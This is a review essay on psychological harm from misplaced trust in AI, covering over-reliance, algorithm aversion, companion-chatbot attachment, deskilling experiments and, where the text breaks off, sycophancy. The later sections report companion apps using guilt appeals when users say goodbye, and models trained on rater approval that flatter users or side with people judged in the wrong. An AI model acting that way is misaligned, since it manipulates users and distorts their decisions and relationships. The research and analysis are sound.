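# Over-reliance, algorithm aversion and emotional attachment: how misplaced trust in AI can cause psychological harm

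## What it means to trust an AI system too much, too little or as a friend

People trust an AI system when they expect it to help them but cannot be certain that it will. That trust can be more or less than the system warrants, or it can turn into a personal bond. A student who copies a chatbot's wrong answer into an assignment without checking it trusts the chatbot too much. A patient who rejects sound treatment advice because a computer program produced it trusts the program too little. A man who has talked with the same chatbot every evening for a year, and grieves when an update changes its manner, has formed a personal bond with it.

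The student's mistake is over-reliance, which means following or using an AI system when it would be better to check it, overrule it or do without it. Professionals make this mistake too. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. The patient shows algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named in 2015. It means rejecting an algorithm's help when the same or worse help from a person would be acceptable. The man's grief is a sign of emotional entanglement, which covers any emotional bond with an AI system strong enough to affect the user's mood, choices or relationships.

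### Trust is an attitude, reliance an act

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, such as leaving the autopilot on or pasting in a chatbot's answer. Lee and See borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. So an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a clerk may distrust a program but use it anyway because the queue is long.

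People can rely heavily on an AI system even when they have a low opinion of it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science while the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students thought teaching assistants were more competent than AI, but avoided asking them for fear of looking foolish. They expected the AI to make mistakes, yet used it constantly because it was available at two in the morning and nobody was watching. One said, "I use it way more than I probably should." The interviews show that this kind of reliance can happen, but eight volunteers from one discipline are too few to show how common it is.

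A questionnaire about trust does not measure reliance. Records of real conversations capture what users type next, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they leave private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on autopilots, alarms and industrial control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions, and disuse is neglect or underuse. They attributed disuse largely to false alarms, and to designers who forget how rare the dangerous condition is. If a fault occurs in one hour out of every thousand, and an alarm that never misses it also goes off in one per cent of the other hours, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. Operators who learn to ignore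 that alarm are responding reasonably to a bad design. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how this affects the people still working in it.

Lee and See opened their review with examples of too much and too little trust. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take control as it crashed an Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

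Their remedy was calibration, which means matching trust to how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Too much trust can lead to misuse, and too little can lead to disuse. Lee and See added that trust also needs resolution, so that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and specificity, so that trust attaches to particular functions and moments. Someone who trusts a chatbot equally on spelling and on drug doses lacks specificity, even if their average level of trust is right.

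Lowering trust does not necessarily calibrate it. In the interviews for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some people who had encountered a chatbot's invented facts stopped using it instead of becoming more selective. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) raises the same concern about health information, where lower trust may lead people to avoid AI entirely without improving their judgement.

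### One hundred cases

How much a person trusts an AI system is different from whether they trust it in the right cases. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and after each one sees an AI system's answer and may switch to it. The person's first answer is right on 70 questions and the AI's answer on 80. Both are right on 60, only the AI on 20, only the person on 10, and neither on 10.

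| Who is right | Cases | Always follow the AI | Always ignore it | Perfect calibration | A fallible user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| Only the person | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers | 100 | 80 | 70 | 90 | 77 |

The fallible user follows the AI in 5 of the 10 cases where only she was right, and rejects its advice in 8 of the 20 cases where only the AI was right, so she over-relies and under-relies within the same hour. Her score of 77 is higher than she would have achieved unaided, but lower than if she had always followed the AI.

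Researchers can measure both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, ten of which use a pair of ratios from Schemmer and colleagues. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the formulas. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the AI's answer when only the AI is right. Switching in 12 of 20 such cases gives a score of 0.6. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their own answer when only they are right. Keeping it in 5 of 10 such cases gives 0.5. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first ratio and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores 0 and 1. The most common measure in the review, plain accuracy, doesn't separate the two errors, so many mixtures of them could produce the same score of 77. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used novices, so the typical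 figures describe lay people and crowd workers better than doctors or pilots.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between losses from following an AI too often or too seldom and losses from following it in the wrong cases. A simplified version of its method fits the example. The user switched to the AI's answer in 17 of the 30 disagreements and scored 77, 13 points below the ideal 90. If she had made the same number of switches but chosen them perfectly, she would have scored 87. So only 3 of the 13 points come from how often she relied on the AI, and 10 come from failing to tell good advice from bad. If she had chosen her 17 switches at random, she could have expected about 76, so she can hardly tell good advice from bad at all. A general instruction to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would do little for her. Even following it every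 time would yield only 80.

A score of 90 is the highest possible, and it assumes that something in each case lets the person find out who is right. With weaker clues, the best possible score is between 80 and 90. With no clues, the sensible policy is to always follow the AI, which looks like blind faith to an observer.

In experiments, access to an AI that performs better than they do usually helps people, but they usually don't get the full benefit. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of 1,955 effect sizes, found that people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), an earlier analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, members of the same team, had put that shortfall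 at 0.23. It found that the combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the person, but better than the person alone when the person outperformed the AI. Results vary enormously between tasks, so these averages don't predict what will happen in a given hospital or office, but the overall pattern is robust enough to take seriously.

### Trust in goodwill

The grieving man doesn't fit in that table. He trusts that the chatbot is on his side, but he may never have asked it for a fact, and if he did, he may have checked the answer.

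Lee and See's scheme can also describe a user who trusts an AI system as a friend. They found three recurring grounds for trust in the literature, which they named performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why it exists). Between people, purpose corresponds to benevolence, the belief that the other person means well. For a machine, they took it to mean whether people use it as its designers intended. But users can attribute benevolence to a machine too, and its accuracy does not show whether they are right to. A user could safely copy the answers of a system that scored 100 out of 100, but could still fall in love with it. The nearest thing to goodwill that the user could check is the intent of the company behind the product.

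Errors may not correct this kind of trust either. Lee and See cite research on close relationships which found that trust based on a partner's motives was less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. If the same is true of chatbots, a mistake that leads the student to check her sources may not weaken the man's bond. Attachment theory, which describes how people bond with those who comfort them, is one explanation of why such bonds form.

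ELIZA is the first well-known example and the simplest. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote it in the early 1960s as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines; according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he did not intend to invent the chatbot. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains how the program worked. It scanned a typed sentence for keywords and prioritized higher-ranked ones. Each keyword had templates for splitting the sentence into parts, and each template had rules for reassembling them. Given "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA matched "you" and "me", kept the word between them, and printed "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or reused an earlier reply.

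Weizenbaum's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients to keep talking by repeating their own words back to them. Weizenbaum chose the role because a therapist can ask about boats without seeming to know nothing about them. The patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum wrote that this assumption comes from the patient and maintains "his sense of being heard and understood".

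In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) reported that his secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA and knew it was a program, asked to try it. After a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He presented this as evidence of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding. By 1976 he was alarmed, and wrote that short exposure to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

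The anecdote about Weizenbaum's secretary has been taken to show more than it does. Berry and Ciston (2024), who study ELIZA's history in the MIT archives, found several versions of the program's most famous published conversation, with signs that someone had edited it, and they suspect that Weizenbaum drew on more than one user. They do think that the secretary existed and used the program. But wanting privacy is not evidence of dependence or distress, and Weizenbaum measured neither. ELIZA does show that people can treat an exchange as personal even when they know they are typing to a machine. It also shows that the machine needs to get very little right for this to happen, since ELIZA had almost no answers to give.

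Companies now sell companion chatbots, which are conversational AI products built for an ongoing personal relationship rather than as general-purpose assistants. The safeguards companies add to both kinds of product include technical filters, software that inspects messages to or from a model and blocks, rewrites or flags those it classifies as harmful.

### Four kinds of outcome

People can misplace their trust in an AI system without suffering harm. Researchers have looked for four kinds of outcome, which require different methods to detect.

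Worse decisions are the easiest harm to measure, because researchers can score the answers, as in the hundred cases. They can have grave consequences, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' example of an unsafe treatment plan, but a person can make a bad decision and still feel well.

Detecting a loss of skill or persistence requires taking the AI away and observing how well the person manages and how soon they give up. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish a single failure of judgement from overdependence, a habit of letting the system do what people could do themselves, and note that either can occur without the other. They worry more about language models, which still make mistakes and can take over reasoning, writing and judgement at once, than about calculators, which are highly reliable and replace one narrow skill.

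Researchers mostly measure distress and lower well-being with questionnaires on mood, loneliness and dependence. Psychological harm here means lasting distress, worse mental health, or the loss of the motivation, confidence or relationships that well-being depends on. By that definition, the student's wrong answer is not psychological harm, and forgetting a skill counts only if she also loses her confidence or her will to try. The man's grief is harder to classify. He would also feel separation distress, or sadness at losing contact, if the chatbot had done him good, so a bad week after an update does not by itself show that the chatbot harmed him.

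Clinical crises are emergencies that need professional care, such as psychotic episodes or suicide attempts. They are rare enough that a trial with a few hundred participants may well include none, and no ethics board would let researchers try to provoke one. Researchers therefore learn about them mainly from doctors' case reports, lawsuits and company records, which seldom show what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

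## Theories of how misplaced trust does harm

Researchers have proposed several ways misplaced trust could lead to harm. Each is a chain of steps, so evidence against any one step counts against the whole chain.

### Practice lost and help refused

In the simplest theory, the harm begins when people use AI to save effort, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. A student who hands a task to an AI system gets less practice at it. Her skill fades, or never forms if she is still learning. The task then feels harder without help, so she turns to the system sooner, and gives up sooner when it is unavailable. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, attribute deskilling, the loss of an ability because a machine does the work, to both excessive dependence on AI and excessive trust in it.

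Causation may also run the other way, with low confidence leading people to rely on AI. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* (2025), a review of psychological theory, cites studies in which people with low self-efficacy (little belief in their own ability) were more likely to come to rely on AI. The student may have lacked confidence before she first used a chatbot. The review also cites research linking better academic performance with more reliance, which fits neither explanation well.

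Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, mapped 37 studies of problematic AI use. They found converging evidence of weaker skills, and of worse performance when AI was unavailable. But almost all the studies were surveys, and most of these questioned people only once. Self-reports can also be wrong, as when a student believes her writing has suffered but nobody has tested it. A stronger test would give AI to a random half of a class for some weeks, then compare how well both halves work without it. If they did equally well, the theory that AI use does harm by weakening skills would fail. The AI half might even do better, if they had spent the time saved on harder problems. Petrova (2026), in *Heavy ChatGPT use linked to intellectual laziness and social isolation*, reports research suggesting that heavy reliance can erode critical thinking and memory,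 while thoughtful collaborative use might boost creativity and confidence.

Algorithm aversion does harm by making people use AI too little. A common explanation is that people expect machines to be consistent but expect other people to make occasional mistakes. One visible mistake therefore reduces their trust in a program more than it would reduce their trust in a person, and they stop using the program and lose its help. The AI in the hundred cases was right 80 times. If its errors fall at random, the chance of at least one in its first five answers is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A user who gives up at the first error will probably be back to her own 70 per cent accuracy within five cases.

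Someone following the same rule would drop a human adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time even sooner, because that adviser has an 83 per cent chance of making an error in the first five answers. So a fall in use after a mistake shows algorithm aversion only if it is larger than the fall after a person makes the same mistake. The harm depends on what the program was offering. A patient who rejects sound treatment advice may stay ill, but someone who ignores a film recommendation loses very little.

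### Companions as attachment figures

Attachment theory first described the bond between infants and their caregivers, and researchers later extended it to adults. It holds that stress activates an innate system that drives people to seek someone who makes them feel safe, called an attachment figure. An attachment bond has four markers. The person wants to stay close to the figure, turns to the figure for comfort in distress (a safe haven), draws enough security from the figure to explore and pursue goals elsewhere (a secure base), and suffers when separated from the figure (separation distress).

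A chatbot can become such a figure only if the user responds to it as if it had a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this to seeing faces in clouds. They call it linguistic pareidolia, in which fluent, responsive language gives the impression of a mind. They cite an evolutionary explanation that people err towards seeing agents because mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator does little harm, while failing to notice a real one can be fatal. As with ELIZA, people can respond this way even when they know the chatbot is a program.

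De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of companion chatbots show all four markers. For closeness, he cites interviews with 14 users of the companion app Replika, who talked to it daily for minutes or hours, and some of whom kept it open while they worked. In a survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. For separation distress, he cites users' grief after app updates, which Boles (2026) also reported in *Chatbot attachment issues*. He also cites a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than that of any other technology they rated, but did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed. Expected mourning is better evidence of attachment than expected disappointment, because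 customers can be disappointed in any product that gets worse.

De Freitas's evidence for a safe haven comes from experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger did. In another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more, although those pairs had first met briefly in person. De Freitas acknowledges that the secure base has the least support. His evidence for it includes a six-week study in which students felt more connected to their university after using a wellness companion, and a survey in which 18 per cent of teenagers used companions to practise social interactions.

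De Freitas goes further and calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects". He compares them with possessions, celebrities, pets and people on seven features, and only AI companions have all seven. They reply to what the user says, appear to empathise, are always available, seem sentient, validate feelings, don't seem to judge, and can appear to need care. People fall short mainly because they aren't always available and can seem to judge. But the number of features doesn't measure the strength of a bond. Pets have fewer, yet Replika users expected to mourn a pet more than their AI companion.

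De Freitas uses "reciprocal" for replies that depend on what the user has said, while *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines the same kind of human-AI bond as one-way and non-reciprocal.

De Freitas thinks attachment can be beneficial. In his account, trouble begins when the companion becomes unreliable, for example when an update changes its manner or it responds badly to a mention of self-harm. The user can no longer count on comfort, worries about the relationship and seeks reassurance more intensely, a pattern psychologists call hyperactivation. Researchers could test whether the grieving man's bond is attachment by offering him a new chatbot with the same abilities. If it comforted him just as well from the first evening, his bond would have been with the service rather than that particular companion. If he still turned to the old one under stress and missed it in particular, the attachment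 account would be much more plausible.

### Care for a machine that seems to need it

People also have a caregiving system, which moves them to protect and comfort others who seem distressed. De Freitas argues that companion apps can exploit it. When the app sends a message expressing sadness or need, the user feels responsible, and leaving starts to feel like abandoning someone. Companies that earn money from engagement have a reason to build this in, and an audit of major companion apps found such appeals when users said goodbye. Leaving is then harder for a user who is also attached, because he gives up his own comfort and feels he is deserting a companion that seems to need him.

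The second step of the argument is that care that goes to a chatbot may no longer go to friends or family, even if the user has plenty of free time. De Freitas suspects that older people who have lost relatives or pets are especially vulnerable, along with adolescents, whose sensitivity to social cues develops faster than their impulse control.

He derives two predictions. The first is that guilt appeals should hold users longer if researchers strengthen those users' attachment, for example through personalisation or repeated conversation. If the appeals worked equally well on devoted users and people new to the app, curiosity or ordinary politeness could explain why users delay leaving. The second is that feelings of responsibility for the AI should help explain why heavier users substitute it for people, even after researchers account for comfort-seeking.

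### Wanting more and enjoying less

In 1993 the addiction researchers Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that some people keep using things they no longer enjoy much because wanting and liking depend on partly separate processes in the brain. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the brain more responsive to cues that predict the drug, so craving grows while pleasure stays level or fades. If the theory applied to chatbots, a user would start by having rewarding conversations. A notification or an empty evening would then become a cue, and the user would open the app with increasing urgency and decreasing pleasure.

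Much of the case for applying this theory to chatbots rests on analogy. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* summarises a 2025 paper that combined addiction neuroscience with an examination of popular chatbot interfaces. Such work can identify features that might encourage compulsive use, but to find out whether they do, researchers must repeatedly ask the same users how much they enjoyed the last conversation and how much they want the next. If wanting rose while liking fell, the theory would be supported. If both fell, the novelty would be wearing off, and if both rose, the users would be enjoying themselves. A month-long trial that used steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity, has compared wanting and liking in this way.

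Hours of use alone can't show whether using an AI companion is harmful. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can accompany casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a central role in managing emotions. Some evidence also counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive. De Freitas cites a 21-day trial in which 183 participants either talked to a companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

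### Time and company lost

Social displacement occurs when people spend time and effort on an AI system that they would otherwise have spent on human contact. An evening with a chatbot counts if the user would otherwise have seen or called friends, but not if they would have watched television. Displacement may also work through motivation, since someone whose loneliness a chatbot has relieved may feel less need to call anyone.

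*Human 2.0?*, a narrative review, suggests that users may also come to see AI companions as more attentive than real people and lose interest in seeking human company. In a survey reported by the Khazanah Research Institute, 42 per cent of users agreed that AI companions are easier to talk to than real people, and 31 per cent felt that companions understand them better. Users who hold these views could still see their friends as often as before.

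Attachment theory also allows for the opposite effect, in which a companion chatbot serves as a secure base and gives its user the confidence to approach people. Practising conversations with it might help too. To tell which effect occurs, researchers would have to measure contact with people over time in one group with the chatbot and one without it. A fall only in the chatbot group would support displacement, and a rise only in that group would support the secure-base effect. De Freitas notes that two of the most important longer studies, a four-week trial and a twelve-month panel, had no comparison group without AI.

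Surveys have trouble showing whether chatbot use comes before or after the harm. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes a survey of 496 users in which media dependence partly accounted for a link between emotional interaction with Replika and poorer communication with people. The survey was cross-sectional, so its results could also arise if people turned to Replika because they already found communication hard. Causation may run both ways. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers in which chatbot use and loneliness were positively related in each direction.

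Displacement of offline relationships may not feel bad at the time. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reported both effects, and a questionnaire that measured only mood would miss the damage to those connections.

### Approval as a training signal

A chatbot's manner may come partly from its training. Developers ask people to rate or compare a model's replies, then adjust the model to produce more of the replies they approve of. Raters judge a reply soon after reading it, when agreement and warmth are pleasant and any bad consequences have yet to appear. A model trained on those judgements may become sycophantic, meaning it agrees with, flatters or validates users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

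A slight preference for flattery among raters is enough to make a model flatter users. If raters choose a flattering reply over a candid one in 55 of every 100 comparisons, a model that only maximises its wins will flatter every time. Developers can counter this by penalising large departures from the original model, or by teaching raters to mark flattery down.

Sycophancy could contribute to most of the other causal chains. Dagnino and colleagues describe a conversational partner that rarely challenges the user, which makes the demands of human relationships less appealing by comparison. *Techno-emotional projection* describes "emotional looping", in which repeated exchanges reinforce what the user already expects. A user who discusses a bad plan with such a system may become more confident in the plan.

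To test the mechanism, researchers could check whether a model flatters more after approval training than before it. They could also randomly assign people to use one version or the other and compare how they fare months later. Evidence that raters dislike flattery, or that both groups of users do equally well, would count against the theory.

Commercial incentives make companies less likely to run the second comparison unprompted. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that companies have no apparent economic reason to encourage users to disengage. They add that developers can recognise a hateful message on sight, whereas gradual harm to thinking or mental health may only become apparent across many conversations. Their keyword search of leading AI conferences in 2025 found 10 articles on such harms among about 18,000. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed some, but probably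 too few to account for such a small share.

### Attachment, addiction or neither

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues are much less confident than De Freitas about what these bonds are. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes their critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots (ten peer-reviewed, two preprints). They accept that people form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but conclude that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

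Both sides use the same four markers of attachment but disagree about what satisfies them. De Freitas draws his evidence from different groups: Replika users for closeness, experimental participants for comfort, and students with a wellness app for the secure base. This suggests that each marker occurs in some users of AI companions, but it does not show that any one person has all four towards the same companion, as a stable attachment bond would require. De Freitas also co-wrote the studies he cites on mourning and on relief from loneliness, so independent replication would be valuable.

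Dolan and De Freitas both cite a survey of student Replika users. Dolan reports that 90 per cent of the students were lonely and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. De Freitas cites the 3 per cent who said that it had helped prevent them from committing suicide. These answers are good evidence that some students found comfort in the app, which is the safe-haven marker of attachment. They provide little evidence about the other three markers, and Impram and Szabo's team insist that companionship is different from attachment.

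The records of the review's original search no longer exist, so the reviewers had to check their sources again, and their list is not exhaustive. The review also covers work only up to 2025, while De Freitas draws on work published in 2026. A review like this can establish that researchers have not demonstrated attachment, but users may still have it.

The two accounts are closer on addiction. The review reserves the term "problematic use" for people who lose control of the habit, let it crowd out other priorities, or continue despite conflict and real harm. De Freitas argues that users become attached to companions but does not claim that companions are addictive. Others do, including Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), who distinguish escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes" in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. Yankouskaya,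 Liebherr and Ali, in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, point to increased tolerance and conflict with daily priorities. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* calls AI addiction an emerging subtype of behavioural addiction, but concedes that DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, does not include it.

These claims deserve attention, but much of this literature relies on poor measurements. Dagnino and colleagues found researchers using the terms "dependence", "over-reliance" and "addiction" interchangeably. Many questionnaires adapt scales for smartphone or internet addiction. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, scales built on addiction symptoms may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence. For example, a student who needs a chatbot to finish an essay and a man who misses his chatbot companion could both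 report unease when the chatbot is offline.

*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes a more useful division, with separate assessments of the strength of the bond, the user's ability to pause or adapt, and any lasting distress or effects on sleep, responsibilities or relationships. The man who grieves after an update but sleeps, works and sees his family would score high only on the strength of the bond.

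De Freitas's argument and the review's stricter reading are both consistent with three claims: people form bonds with chatbots that matter to them, some find real comfort in those bonds, and a strong bond is not in itself a disorder. Grief after an update is evidence of separation distress, but that is only one of the four markers of attachment. Current evidence does not support the claim that companions provide a secure base, or any general claim that they are addictive. Caregiving capture is plausible but still needs to be tested.

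### How large and how common

Even if a theory correctly explains how misplaced trust causes harm, it does not establish how many people are harmed or how badly. In a chain of four steps, if half of the people who reach each step go on to the next, about 6 in every 100 who start will reach the end, compared with about 66 if nine in ten go on. Both figures fit the same theory, and the harm at the end could be as minor as a missed phone call or as serious as a broken marriage.

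Several mechanisms can also affect the same person at once, in opposite directions. If an evening conversation with a chatbot makes a man less lonely but replaces a call to his sister, attachment theory explains the relief and the displacement hypothesis explains the missed call. Nobody can tell whether he ends the month better or worse off without knowing the size of each effect.

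## Experiments and clinical studies on relying too much

Lost practice is the easiest of these mechanisms to test. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested it by giving people an AI assistant and then taking it away. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each session lasted about 10 to 15 minutes.

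### Taking the assistant away

In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, which increased from one step (such as 5/6 − 1/3) to three. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant, GPT-5, in a sidebar for the first 12. Liu and colleagues had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the correct result. Everyone did the last three problems without the assistant. Participants knew from the instructions that it would be missing for some problems, but not which ones. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on the number of correct answers.

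On those last three problems, people who had lost the assistant solved 57 per cent on average and skipped 20 per cent. The controls, who had never had it, solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

Much of this gap may come from the rule for excluding participants. Liu and colleagues dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude anyone who could not do basic fractions. But participants with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 controls (26 per cent) and only 6 of the 191 people with AI (3 per cent), so it removed weak participants mainly from the control group. If both groups started with the same share of weak participants, nearly a quarter of the people left in the AI group were weak. If those people solved none of the last three problems and everyone else did as well as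 the controls, the AI group would have averaged about 56 per cent, almost exactly what Liu and colleagues observed. That is the worst case, but it means the first experiment alone cannot show that the assistant did any harm.

Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 667 people, to remove the flaw. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and apart from the attention check, only those problems decided who stayed in the analysis. The rule now removed about 12 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the controls. This time the controls also had a sidebar, with worked solutions they had already seen. It disappeared at the same point as the assistant, so a sudden change of screen could no longer explain the result.

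The AI group solved 71 per cent of the last three problems and the controls solved 77 per cent. The AI group also skipped more problems, 10 per cent against 7, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

The gap in solved problems was 6 percentage points in the better experiment, down from 17 in the flawed one. With three problems per person, that is about one extra failure for every five or six people. The effect is small but probably real, since a similar gap (78 per cent against 85) appeared among people who had solved all three easy problems.

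The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college admissions test. The 201 participants answered one question on their own, then five with or without the assistant, and then three without it. This time the AI group did clearly worse on both measures. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast. The gap barely changed when they dropped the two weakest people from the AI group to make the groups equal in size.

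| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after losing AI | Solved, controls | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, fairer exclusions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most (61 per cent) had mainly asked for answers, 27 per cent had asked for hints or clarification, and 12 per cent said they had not used it. The losses were concentrated among those who asked for answers, who solved 65 per cent of the last three problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, about the same as the controls.

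Liu and colleagues randomised access to the assistant but let people choose how to use it, so the study does not establish that asking for answers did the damage. Someone who wanted to finish quickly might have copied answers early on and skipped problems later, regardless of any effect the assistant had. All the groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, which counts against a large difference in skill, but easy problems are a poor guide to who will persist with hard ones.

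The people who never used the assistant solved 89 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for the controls, although neither group had any help from AI. The non-users can hardly have learned fractions from an assistant they ignored, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The other groups' choices about using the assistant may also reflect ability or determination. Liu and colleagues say that these findings are not necessarily causal.

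The randomised comparison shows that access to the assistant lowered unaided performance, but not why. In the second experiment, the controls had worked through 11 problems by themselves and seen the right solution after each mistake, while many people in the AI group had copied answers. One of the three test problems was also identical to a practice problem. The AI group's lower scores could therefore reflect missed practice rather than a loss of existing ability.

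That explanation accounts less well for skipping. Liu and colleagues suggest that unaided work feels slower and harder after people have had help that takes seconds. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. They measured neither. They tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so their results don't show how long the effect lasts.

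### Schoolwork, code and essays

According to Liu and colleagues, Bastani and colleagues (2025) also found that high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without it. A second version of the tutor, which supported students' own attempts (scaffolding), partly reduced the loss. This is better evidence for the value of hints than the comparison within the fractions experiment, because the type of tutor was part of the experimental design.

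Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people acquire a skill by attempting, failing and revising, so a tool that does these things for a learner stops the skill from forming, however good the finished work looks. A student who never learns to divide fractions may not notice that the skill is missing, because they never had it.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), examines the same problem among people learning to code. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence of deskilling but group it with small-sample studies. They also cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting losses in performance. If that result holds up, it provides some of the long-term evidence that 15-minute sessions cannot.

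Kosmyna and colleagues followed 54 adults through three 20-minute essay-writing sessions over four months. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) report in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that participants who wrote with a language model recalled quotations less well immediately afterwards. Electrical recordings from the scalp also showed less coordinated brain activity while they wrote. Both results would be expected if these participants did less of the writing themselves. Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that the results do not establish permanent change in the brain, and that early studies of AI in general have not shown a decline that persists after people stop using it.

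### Accepting wrong answers

The assistant in the fractions experiments had the correct solutions, so copying from it did no immediate harm. A student who copies a chatbot's wrong answer, by contrast, makes an immediate mistake and shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even when contrary evidence is available.

In *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for students' uncritical acceptance of AI output, and associate it with shallower learning and less confidence in their own decisions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list cognitive surrender among the effects of sustained AI use, and argue that people who supervise AI agents gradually lose the abilities that supervision requires. The first paper is a review and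 the second a position paper, so both rely on other people's experiments.

An experiment on surrender has to include wrong answers from the AI and show that people could have caught them. Otherwise, as in the hundred cases, people who follow the AI may be making the sensible choice. A good test would give two groups the same problems and the same wrong advice, but ask one group to work out an answer before seeing the advice. If that group rejected many more of the wrong answers, the other group could have caught more of them than it did.

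### Advice that takes the user's side

People often ask chatbots about quarrels, where there may be no correct answer to check against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

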